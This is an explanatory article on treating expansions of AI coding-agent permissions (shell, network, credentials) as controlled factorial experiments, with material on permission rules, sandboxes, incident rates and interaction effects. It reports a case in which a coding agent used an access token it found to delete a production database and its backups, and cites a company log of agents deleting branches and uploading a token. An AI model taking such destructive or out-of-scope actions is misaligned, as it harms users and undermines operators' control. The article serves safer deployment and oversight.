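# Staging expansions of AI agent autonomy as controlled experiments

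## Agent permissions, incidents and the basic terms of an experiment

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts in an environment on a user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent edits files, runs programs, opens web pages or sends requests to other computers, often taking many such steps before it reports back. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

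Operators tend to widen an agent's autonomy over time. They let it run commands without asking, then reach the internet, then use passwords, and they often make several of these changes at once. If the agent later does damage, the operator has little basis for deciding which change caused it. Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with how to arrange changes so that an investigator can tell their effects apart. Applied to agents, it means widening permissions in a planned order, for chosen groups of users, while counting what goes wrong.

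### How permission systems work

An ordinary program sits between the model and the computer, receives each action the model proposes, and determines whether it runs. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, users and administrators set rules for this program. Allow rules let an action run without approval, ask rules make the program prompt the user for approval, and deny rules block the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ban overrides any narrower exception. Anthropic notes in its documentation that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions to the model can therefore change which actions it attempts, but the program still applies the same rules to them.

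In manual mode, most edits, commands and network requests that no rule covers trigger an approval prompt. For a test command, the prompt shows the command and a short description, and the user can accept once, accept and turn off future prompts for that command, hand approvals to an automated reviewer, or refuse. The second option saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. A developer can therefore widen a permission with one keystroke in the middle of a task, so anyone running an experiment needs a record of the rules in force during each piece of work, because they may have changed since the start.

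Prompts can also be so frequent that users stop reading them closely, as Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One response is to automate the checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic now makes this mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate agent approves or denies requests to act outside a protected area. Both products also have a full bypass, a setting that removes all the prompts and has the word "dangerously" in its name.

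A sandbox is a protected area whose limits the operating system enforces whatever the model tries. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a user's own machine can write only to the current workspace and has no network access. The cloud version makes secrets such as access keys available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

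### Capability, permission and the human's role

An operator may allow an agent to do much less than it can. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate systems at the oil company ExxonMobil on separate five-level scales for capability and permitted autonomy, with the capability rating setting a ceiling for the permitted autonomy. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, which puts it on the fourth capability level, but the company runs it one level lower, under human supervision, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data in downstream systems. Another system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is able to carry out tasks but is only allowed to give advice, because wrongly sized equipment cannot be taken back out of a well. Zheng and colleagues compare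 this to human organisations, where an employee who is able to do a job may still need approval first.

An experiment is possible because an operator can change an agent's permissions without changing its model. If only the permission varies, a change in the incident rate may reflect the permission. Replacing the model partway through would spoil the comparison, because capability would change too.

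Feng and colleagues describe autonomy by the role left to the user, in five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes |
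| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, also uses the scale and includes only systems at level 2 or above. But the levels are too coarse for staging an expansion of autonomy. A coding agent that asks before ten kinds of action and one that asks before only one kind both leave the user as an approver, and most of the decisions a company faces about an agent's permissions lie between those two.

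### A running example: permissions A, B and C

A permission is a kind of action that an agent may take without asking a human each time. A grant widens one permission for a defined set of users, teams or tasks. Several grants made to the same set at the same time form a bundle.

Take a company whose coding agent may edit files in its project folder and must ask before doing anything else. The company is considering three grants:

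- **A**: run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without approval.
- **B**: make outbound network connections.
- **C**: read stored credentials, such as the passwords and access tokens that developers keep in configuration files.

A grant can be partial. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which amounts to a partial grant of B.

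The three permissions also overlap. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool does not cut off network access if the agent may use the shell, because shell programs such as curl can reach any address. Similarly, rules that deny access to a file do not stop a Python script from opening it directly. A company that believes it has granted only A may therefore have granted all three. To test A alone, it needs a sandbox that blocks network access and hides the credential files whatever command the agent runs.

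In April 2026, a coding agent used all three to delete the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had encountered a credential mismatch in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it in a single curl command to delete the storage volume on Railway. The command could not have worked without a shell, a network connection and a credential. Railway later recovered the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

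### What counts as an incident

An incident is an agent action that causes unauthorised or harmful effects. The operator fixes the exact definition before counting begins. A near miss is a harmful action that a safeguard blocked, or that someone reversed before it did damage. The PocketOS deletion was an incident even though the data was restored, because customers went without the service in the meantime.

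Defining an incident in advance matters because some cases could be classified either way. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour that includes deleted remote branches (shared copies of code under development), an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. The deleted branches are clearly an incident. Anthropic does not report any harm from the uploaded token, so it counts only if the definition covers unauthorised effects as well as harmful ones. The attempted database changes were a near miss if they never took effect. A company that classified such cases one by one, after learning which permission was involved, could unintentionally bias the result.

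Changes in an agent's environment can also affect whether a mistake becomes an incident or a near miss. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, so the same mistake by the same agent might now be a near miss. A drop in incidents after such a change would be good for customers, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent was making fewer mistakes. An experiment should therefore record near misses separately instead of discarding them.

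Public incident collections differ in whether they separate actual harm from other cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates harm that a real party suffered from capabilities that researchers only demonstrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, uses an incident index that mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits, and acknowledges that the result is a very noisy signal.

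### Why a count needs an exposure

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the number of runs or actions in which an incident could have occurred. A run is one task carried out from start to finish. Suppose one team at the company reports four incidents in a quarter in which its agent completed 40,000 runs, and another reports two incidents in 2,000 runs. The first team had more incidents, but its rate is one in 10,000 runs, compared with one in 1,000 for the second.

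*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the crash reports US regulators collect on self-driving cars don't include distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes however well they drive. Agents have the same problem on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that use of AI is growing substantially faster than incidents, so the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Outsiders often have to estimate how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, estimates exposure to deepfake software from the popularity of its code repositories. A company running its own agent can log every action, but in Codex the export of such records is off by default and has to be switched on.

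The refusal rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, of which 720 went to the automated reviewer and seven were refused. Refusals were 0.07% of all actions, or about 1% of those reviewed. The first figure measures how often refusals interrupt the work overall, and the second measures how often the agent proposes something unacceptable when it tries to leave the sandbox.

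For a permission such as B, the incident rate is often best calculated over only the runs in which the agent encounters the danger, because many tasks never expose the agent to it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured exposure by planting hostile instructions in test environments. Across 33,814 runs, the planted text reached the agent 53.4% of the time. The corresponding failure followed in 20.4% of runs with exposure and 0.2% of runs without it. The failure rate across all runs was about 11%, which understates the rate after exposure by nearly half. A team whose agent rarely opens outside material could therefore record a low incident rate with B while learning very little about the risk of B.

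### Two questions and the terms they need

The company wants to know whether a permission is safe enough to keep and, if harm occurs, which permission caused it. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for answering the other.

An agent is "safe enough" if its incident rate is within a limit that the company has chosen. However, the observed rate may be zero by luck. If runs are independent, an agent that causes an incident in 1% of them still has about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without one. The useful figure is the upper confidence bound, the highest incident rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence. After 100 runs without an incident, the 95% bound is just under 3%, because an agent with a 3% incident rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that record. If the company's limit is one incident in 1,000 runs, 100 incident-free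 runs are far too few to show that the agent meets it.

To find the cause, the company has to compare arms, which are groups that each work under one set of permissions. One arm might have A alone and another both A and B. If the arms also differ in something else that affects incidents, the company cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of B. Statisticians call this confounding. It would arise if the company gave B first to the infrastructure team, whose tasks touch production systems every day.

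In Kumar and colleagues' registry, among the records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well raise the risk of harm, but these percentages are not enough to establish that. The records on autonomous systems include many more events from actual use, while those on less autonomous systems are more often vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, which hardly ever involve a real victim. The registry also has no exposure figures.

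Randomisation is the standard way to keep the arms comparable. The company assigns developers, tasks or runs to arms at random, so that busy teams, risky projects and careless users are spread across the arms without anyone having to identify them. Small groups can still be split unevenly by chance. Larger groups make this less likely, and the statistical analysis allows for the remaining chance imbalance.

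Even a well-randomised experiment can mislead in two ways. A false alarm means concluding that a permission raises the incident rate when it does not, and a missed effect means failing to detect a real rise. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while holding the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Meeting both targets is hard because incidents are rare. Suppose B doubles the rate from one to two incidents per 1,000 runs, and each arm completes 1,000 runs. The arm with B will show more incidents than the other only about six times in ten, and otherwise the arms will tie or B will look safer.

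A permission can also cause harm and still be acceptable. If C triples a rate of one incident in a million runs, it causes harm, but the company may reasonably keep it because incidents would still be rare. If the company instead gives A, B and C to everyone on the same day, it can still check whether the incident rate stays under its limit. But with no arm in which one of the three is missing, it can't use the rates to work out which permission to withdraw after an incident.

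## Why widening several permissions at once hides the cause of incidents

Suppose the company grants permissions A, B and C to all its developers on the same day, and incidents then rise. In every run on record, the agent had either all three permissions or none, so the runs can't separate their effects. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) illustrates the same problem with four runs of a chemical process. Two runs use 250 degrees and 1.0% catalyst, and the other two use 200 degrees and 1.5% catalyst. A difference in yield could come from the temperature or the catalyst. Repeating the four runs a thousand times would not help, because the two settings would still change together.

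Three permissions can affect the incident rate in seven ways: each may change it alone, each of the three pairs may have a joint effect that differs from the sum of its separate effects, and so may all three together. Statisticians call these joint effects interactions. B and C are an obvious pair to worry about, because an agent that can read a password can use it only if it can also connect to other systems, and most valuable systems require a password. An agent with both permissions can delete a database.

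A before-and-after comparison measures only the total:

change in incident rate = A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC

Each term is the amount that one effect adds to the rate, with AB standing for the interaction of A and B. The company has one equation and seven unknowns. A rise of 40 incidents per 10,000 runs is equally consistent with A adding all 40 and with B adding 60 while A prevents 20, perhaps because an agent with a shell can test its work before submitting it. More runs would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much each effect contributed. Anything else that changed on the same day, such as the model version, adds an eighth term.

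### Eight combinations of three permissions

Three permissions can be on or off in eight combinations, which statisticians call cells. Suppose that the company could run 10,000 tasks in each cell, and that the true incident rates would lead it to expect these counts:

| Permissions | Expected incidents in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 10 |
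| B and C | 50 |
| A, B and C | 50 |

The shell permission is harmless here, and the network and credentials permissions are each harmless unless the agent has both. The company does not know this and has to infer it from the cells it runs. Real counts would vary around the expected ones (a cell with 10 expected incidents will usually produce between 4 and 16), but the expected counts are enough to compare the designs.

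If the company compares no permissions with the full bundle, it sees 10 incidents without the bundle and 50 with it. The gap is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so the company can be confident that the bundle caused the increase, but it can't tell which part of the bundle was responsible. The cautious response is to withdraw all three permissions, although the company could safely have kept A together with either B or C.

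A more careful company might test one permission at a time, comparing A, B and C individually against a cell with none of them. It expects 10 incidents in each of the four cells. After finding no effect from any single permission, it grants all three, and the incident rate rises fivefold. *DoE for Troubleshooting and Improvement*, a textbook chapter on the design of experiments, warns that testing factors separately is ineffective when simultaneous changes to several of them cause the result. More runs of this design would not reveal the cause, because no cell includes both B and C.

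Some companies would keep each permission after it passed and add the next one on top. The expected counts are then 10 with A, 10 with A and B, and 50 with all three, so C appears to be the cause. If the company had granted C before B, it would have blamed B. One-at-a-time testing works well if the effects of permissions add up, because the separate effects then predict their combined effect. It is easy to run and explain, which may be why people use it.

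A full factorial design uses all eight cells. To estimate the average effect of A, called its main effect, the company compares the four cells that include A with the four that don't. It expects 80 incidents in 40,000 runs on each side, so A makes no difference. The same comparison for B gives 120 incidents against 40, an average of 20 extra incidents per 10,000 runs, and C gives the same figure. B's average is misleading, because splitting the runs by whether the agent also had C shows that B adds no incidents without C and 40 per 10,000 runs with it. The difference between those two effects, 40, is the B–C interaction.

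The result does not rule out a small effect from A. The 95% confidence interval for A's average effect would run from about 6 fewer incidents to 6 more per 10,000 runs. The company might care more about what A adds when the agent already has B and C. Only two cells allow that comparison, with 50 expected incidents each, so an effect of about 20 incidents in either direction would remain possible.

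A full factorial also needs fewer runs, since every run contributes to the estimate for every permission. If the company divided the same 80,000 runs equally among the four one-at-a-time cells, it would compare 20,000 runs with A against 20,000 without. It would need 160,000 runs to match the factorial's 40,000 on each side. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a factorial trial of seven components of a therapy for depression. The investigators calculated that they needed 632 participants for 80% power to detect a small effect of any one component. Seven separate experiments of that size would need 4,424. The investigators also accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each component, double the usual figure, because they thought it worse to discard a component that worked. A company looking for harmful permissions has a similar reason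 to tolerate more false alarms, since missing an effect leaves a dangerous permission in use.

Researchers have already run full factorial experiments on agents. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested all eight on/off combinations of three tools, though they measured task success, not incidents.

The method depends on each cell containing only the permissions on its label. Without a sandbox that keeps the shell (A) away from the network and the credential files, all four cells with A would in practice contain all three permissions, and the company should expect 50 incidents in each. It would then estimate average effects of 30 for A and 10 each for B and C, and conclude that the shell was the main danger. That would be correct in one sense, because granting the shell would have granted everything else. But the company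 might withdraw the shell when it only needed to add a sandbox.

### Half the cells, and a wrong answer

Ronald Fisher developed full factorials for agricultural research at the Rothamsted station in England, and in 1945 David Finney introduced fractional factorials, which run only a selected part of a full factorial. For three permissions, a standard half-fraction has four cells, which seem a sensible set of tests: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together.

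Suppose the company splits its 80,000 runs among these four cells, with 20,000 in each. It expects 20 incidents in each single-permission cell and 100 in the cell with all three. To estimate the effect of A, it compares the two cells that include A with the two that don't. The averages are 30 and 10 incidents per 10,000 runs, so A appears to add 20. The same calculation gives 20 for B and for C, so the company would blame all three permissions equally, including the one that has no effect.

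The fault is in the choice of cells. A is on when B and C are both off (the cell with A alone) or both on (the cell with everything), and off when exactly one of them is on. Comparing runs with and without A is therefore the same as comparing runs in which B and C match with runs in which they differ, which is how an analyst measures the B–C interaction. The estimate for A is A's own effect, which is zero, plus half of the interaction of 40.

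*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the algebra. Each permission becomes a column of signs, plus where it is on and minus where it is off, and columns are multiplied row by row. In this half-fraction, the third permission's column equals the product of the first two, which the handbook writes as 3 = 12. Any column multiplied by itself gives all pluses, so 1 = 23 and 2 = 13. Each permission's own effect is therefore mixed with the interaction of the other two. The design relies on what NIST calls the "sparsity of effects" assumption, that these interactions are small compared with the permissions' own effects.

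An attentive analyst would see that the company's result rules out a simple additive account. If each permission adds 20 incidents and each alone gives 10, an agent with no permissions must have a rate of minus 10, which is impossible. The permissions must therefore interact, but the four tested cells cannot show where. An analyst who assumes that risks multiply would miss this problem, because a rate of about 4.5 incidents with no permissions, multiplied by about 2.2 for each permission, fits all four cells exactly. Any of the four cells the company left out would contradict that account, which predicts about 4.5 incidents with no permissions and about 22 with any pair.

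The other four cells make up the opposite half-fraction, and they give a different wrong answer:

| Cells run | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; all three | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| None; A and B; A and C; B and C | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| All eight | 0 | +20 | +20 |

In the second half, the interaction enters the estimate with the opposite sign, so shell access appears to prevent incidents. Averaging the estimates from the two halves cancels the error and gives the same result as the full factorial experiment.

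### When a fraction is still worth running

A company that starts with a half-fraction can add the missing cells later and still use its original runs. NIST also describes a repair that needs fewer runs, in which an investigator repeats only part of the design with one factor switched. The handbook's example has four factors and starts with eight of the sixteen combinations. Four more runs are enough to separate every two-factor interaction that involves the switched factor from those that don't.

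The company can use the same approach by repeating the B-only and C-only cells with A, the shell, switched on. Adding these two cells to the original four makes six instead of eight, and covers every combination of B and C among agents with the shell. The expected rates for those combinations are 10, 10, 10 and 50 per 10,000 runs, with the rise appearing only when B and C are both present. Adding A to B alone or to C alone does not change the rate, so A is an unlikely cause.

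Testing only a fraction of the combinations becomes more attractive as the number of permissions grows. Five permissions have 32 combinations and 31 possible effects: 5 single effects, 10 interactions of pairs, and 16 interactions of three or more. A full factorial therefore uses about half its capacity to estimate those last 16, many of which are probably negligible. A company can instead test 16 well-chosen combinations, so that each single effect is mixed only with an interaction of four permissions, and each pair interaction only with an interaction of three. This design is much safer than the half-fraction for three permissions, although both leave out half the combinations.

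The assumption that pairs barely interact is harder to defend for agent permissions than for a factory process in which each setting shifts the output a little. One agent action often needs several permissions, as the PocketOS deletion did. A company should therefore choose a fraction of the combinations that separates the effects of pairs from those of single permissions, and preferably from each other. If it can run only a smaller fraction, it should treat the result as a first screening and reserve some runs for a follow-up.

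### What it costs to estimate an interaction

Even with the right cells, the company needs enough runs. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) uses standard errors to derive how many. Suppose an experiment has N runs, half of them with B, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ from run to run. The average effect of B is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The B–C interaction is the effect of B among runs with C minus its effect among runs without C. It combines four averages of N/4 runs each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

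Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the sample. Gelman thinks a typical interaction is about half the size of the average effect, which would require sixteen times the sample. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives figures that follow the same rule. Where the main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes a total sample of 664, detecting one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and detecting one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

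An experiment too small to measure interactions reliably can produce false findings as well as miss real ones. An experiment with 80% power for an average effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. Gelman calculates that if such an interaction does reach statistical significance, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true value, because only exaggerated estimates are large enough to be significant.

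The B–C pattern in the worked example is an exception. B adds nothing without C and 40 incidents with it, so its average effect is 20 and the interaction is 40. The interaction estimate also has twice the standard error, so the two estimates are equally easy to distinguish from zero. If B instead added 15 incidents without C and 25 with it, while C alone still added nothing, B's average effect would still be 20, but the interaction would fall to 10. The same 80,000 runs would then detect the average effect almost every time and the interaction only about one time in three.

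*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the sample size needed to detect an interaction depends on whether an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens under the second condition. When permissions do harm only in combination, the effect of one disappears without the other, and a relatively small sample can detect the interaction. If C merely makes B somewhat worse, the company will struggle to detect the interaction, but missing it will also do less harm because the company will already know that B is risky.

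The interaction among all three permissions is the difference between the B–C interaction with and without A, and its standard error doubles again. Detecting it takes sixteen times the sample needed to detect a single permission's effect of the same size.

The number of cells also doubles with each added permission, from 8 for three permissions to 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* calls this the "fallacy of factorial design" because the method is sound in principle, but each added hypothesis multiplies the number of replicates until the experiment becomes impractical. At 10,000 runs per cell, ten permissions would require more than 10 million runs.

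But the company does not need 10,000 runs in every cell, because each permission is on in half the cells and each pair is on together in a quarter of them, however many permissions it tests. If the overall incident rate stays similar, 80,000 runs spread over 1,024 cells, about 78 in each, would estimate the single and paired effects as precisely as 80,000 runs spread over eight. However, administrators would have to maintain 1,024 sets of rules. Ten permissions also form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company should expect about two false alarms even if no permissions interact. And a danger that requires four particular permissions could arise in only one run out of sixteen.

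### Whether risks add or multiply

So far, "interaction" has meant that the combined effect of two permissions differs from the sum of their separate effects. Analysts also use a multiplicative scale, which compares the combined effect with the product of the separate effects, and the two scales can give different answers from the same data. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines both. Let p00 be the incident rate with neither permission, p10 the rate with only the first, p01 the rate with only the second, and p11 the rate with both. On the additive scale, the interaction is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, and zero means no interaction. On the multiplicative scale, it is (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01), and one means no interaction.

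Suppose, unlike in the worked example, that B and C are each harmful alone. The rate is 10 incidents per 10,000 runs with neither, 20 with only B and 30 with only C. If the risks add, the company should expect 40 incidents with both, because B adds 10 and C adds 20 to the original 10. If they multiply, it should expect 60, because B doubles the rate and C triples it. If the company observes 50, it can correctly say that the combination is worse than expected on the additive scale, with a positive interaction of 10 incidents, and milder than expected on the multiplicative scale, at 0.83 times the expected rate.

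A different statistical method cannot remove the conflict. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the scales. In this example, the joint rate cannot be both 40 and 60. A report that two permissions "do not interact" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

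Analysts often test for interaction on whatever scale their software uses. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, so it tests for interaction on a multiplicative scale. For rare incidents, odds and rates are almost the same. If B and C together produced 60 incidents, a logistic regression would find almost no interaction, even though that is 20 more incidents than adding their separate effects would predict.

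For a decision about permissions, the additive scale is usually the better choice because the harm to the company depends on the number of incidents, not on ratios. Epidemiologists have debated the same choice, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* reports that Rothman and others prefer the additive scale. It gives the example of smoking and asbestos, whose combined effect on lung cancer exceeds the sum of their separate effects, so reducing either exposure also reduces the harm that the other does. With B and C both in place, there are 60 incidents. Withdrawing only B would leave 30, because it would prevent the 10 that B causes alone and the 20 that arise only from the combination.

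The choice of scale hardly matters in the eight-cell example because the B–C interaction is large on both, with 40 extra incidents on the additive scale and a factor of five on the multiplicative scale.

### The case for bundling

Speed is one good reason for companies to grant permissions together. If each grant needs a month of observation, granting three in sequence takes three months, while granting them together takes one. A factorial experiment also takes only one month, because it tests different combinations of permissions at the same time.

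A better reason is that some permissions are useful only together. To deploy a new version of a program, an agent has to run a command, connect to a server and log in. With B but not C, it can reach the server but can't log in. Developers assigned to that combination may log in themselves or give up on the agent, and their remaining runs will no longer resemble the work the company wanted to study. The company would devote an eighth of its runs to each such combination to measure the incident rate of a setup nobody intends to use.

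If the company will grant either all three permissions or none, it can treat the bundle as a single permission. It randomly assigns developers to the bundle or to no permissions and compares the incident rates. In the worked example, it finds 50 incidents with the bundle and 10 without, so it refuses the bundle. It can make this decision without estimating the seven unknown effects, but it still has to randomise, because a before-and-after comparison would mix the bundle's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime.

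If the bundle fails, the company must give up all three permissions or begin the factorial experiment it skipped. If the bundle passes, the result applies only to the three permissions together. A team that later receives B and C without A is working under an untested combination, which might be worse if A had been preventing some incidents.

A company can also bundle only some of the permissions. Suppose it suspects that network access (B) and credentials (C) interact, so it tests them as one unit and shell access (A) separately. It then needs four cells, with no permissions, A alone, B and C together, and all three. The expected rates are 10, 10, 50 and 50 incidents per 10,000 runs. Adding B and C together raises the rate by 40, while adding A makes no difference, so the developers can keep shell access. This design needs no more cells than the half-fraction that implicated all three permissions.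 However, the company would not learn that B and C are each safe alone, so it might withdraw both when withdrawing either one would be enough.

The company's suspicion also has to be right. If it had paired A with B instead, the four cells would be no permissions, A with B, C alone, and all three, with expected rates of 10, 10, 10 and 50. The company would learn that C is dangerous when combined with A and B together, but not whether the shell or the network makes it dangerous.

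## In what order to grant permissions, and to whom

A factorial design lists the combinations to compare, but the company still has to decide which to try first and which teams should try them. If one combination is dangerous, the order affects how much harm it does before anyone notices.

### Eight sets of permissions and six routes

The eight possible sets of permissions can't all be ranked by how much autonomy they give. An agent with A and B can do everything that an agent with A alone can do, and more, so the larger set gives more autonomy. But A alone and B alone each allow something the other doesn't, so neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order. A company that adds one permission at a time can add the three in any order, which gives six routes from none to all.

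Partial grants increase the number of possible sets. If network access has three levels (none, approved destinations, anywhere), there are twelve sets instead of eight. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) treats each capability as a separate scale and proves that the combined settings form a lattice, so any two settings have a largest setting within both. A company with two teams on different settings can find this common fallback by taking the lower level of each permission.

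Many rollout plans use a single ladder instead. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends that an automated workflow first only report, then preview its proposed changes, then make real changes outside production if necessary, and finally write to the live system. A ladder is easy to administer, but if its steps are permissions, it follows one of the six routes and visits four of the eight sets, which gives only three changes in the incident rate from which to estimate seven effects. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate autonomy level for each of an agent's skills. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality falls.

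Ranking the permission sets by risk is harder than ranking them by what they allow. Cancer researchers face the same problem with drug combinations. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High-Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 48 possible rankings, from least to most toxic, for three drugs at two doses each, assuming that a higher dose of any drug never makes a combination safer. The eight permission sets also have 48 possible rankings if an extra permission never reduces the risk, and more if it can. Whichever of the six routes the company chooses, it has to find out which ranking is correct.

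### Four grounds for an order, and where they conflict

The usual advice is to grant reversible actions before irreversible ones. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to source control as reversible, because developers can restore the earlier version, but not an agent's control commands to a chemical plant. A company might also grant low-damage actions before high-damage ones, frequent actions before rare ones because they yield evidence faster, and dangerous combinations last. Applied to A, B and C, with the shell confined to a sandbox, these grounds give different orders:

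| Ground | Suggested order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible first | A, C, B | Developers can restore files and replace an exposed password, but nobody can recall data once it has left |
| Low damage first | A, B, C | The sandbox limits A, B can leak project files, and C can expose every system the credentials open |
| Frequent first | A, B, C | Most coding tasks need a shell, and few need a password |
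| Dangerous combinations last | B or C last | The pair does harm that neither does alone |

The order of B and C depends on whether the company worries more about permanence or scale. Sorting permissions by type of action can mislead here. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates read-only tools as low risk, and tools that send, delete or pay as medium or high. Opening a password file is only reading, so applying these ratings literally would put C first, even though the danger lies in what the password unlocks.

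Actions the agent takes often provide evidence faster, but they also create more chances for incidents. Suppose the agent completes 5,000 runs a week and uses the shell in 60% of them, the network in 20% and credentials in 2%. The company would observe 3,000 runs with shell use in one week, but it would need three weeks to observe as many with network use and thirty weeks for credentials. If every use carried the same risk, the shell would also cause thirty times as many incidents a week as credentials. Starting with frequent actions therefore makes sense only when each mistake does little harm.

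The eight-cell example showed that permissions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they can do, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, two of which together unlock the third. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies the same idea to add-ons for coding assistants. It records which of eight capabilities each add-on has, including outbound network and credential access, and defines ten forbidden combinations. An agent with several add-ons has all their capabilities, so two add-ons that pass inspection separately may fail together.

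Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* turns this into a counting rule. It lists three risky properties and says an agent should have no more than two of them in a session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). These properties are not the same as A, B and C in the worked example, and a limit of two would not protect the company there, because B and C are already dangerous together.

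A is the obvious permission for this company to grant first. The company could then grant B to some teams, limited to approved destinations, and C to others, limited to credentials for test systems. Some permissions may never need to be permanent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For sensitive systems, it recommends granting access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

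The company should also decide in advance where the expansion stops. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts gradual grants below a fixed ceiling but objects to schemes in which good performance raises the ceiling. A suitable ceiling might be that no agent ever has open network access and production credentials together, however many clean months it has completed. That would rule out granting all the permissions, so the company would no longer be choosing among six possible orders for doing so.

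### Choosing between actions, runs, users and teams

The company also has to choose the unit of assignment, which is what it assigns to each arm of the experiment. Smaller units are more numerous but more likely to affect each other, which statisticians call interference. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which changes what the other drivers do, so comparing the two groups gives the wrong answer.

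Agents interfere with each other in at least three ways:

- **Shared code.** An agent with network access adds a compromised software package to the project. An agent without network access runs it the next day.
- **Shared credentials.** An agent with C copies a token into a settings file, where an agent without C finds it.
- **Learning by users.** Developers who stop checking every step while they have the grant may stay less careful when they return to an agent without it.

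All three can move incidents into the wrong arm. Suppose the rate without B is 10 incidents per 10,000 runs and B adds 20, but 5 of the extra incidents show up in an equally large arm without B. The company would record 25 incidents with B and 15 without, and estimate that B adds 10, half its true effect.

Individual actions are usually too small a unit to randomise. An agent may read a password in one action and misuse it six actions later, so the permission in force when the damage occurs may not be the one that made it possible. Randomising by run avoids this and provides the most units of the remaining options, but successive runs often edit the same files. Randomising by user keeps each developer's habits within one arm, but developers in different arms may still share code. Randomising by team keeps most of these effects inside one arm if each team has its own repository and credentials,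 so it is usually the better choice for B and C. However, it provides few units, and runs within a team resemble each other, so 10,000 runs from one team provide less information than 10,000 from many. Randomising by organisation would limit interference further, but only a vendor with many customers could do it.

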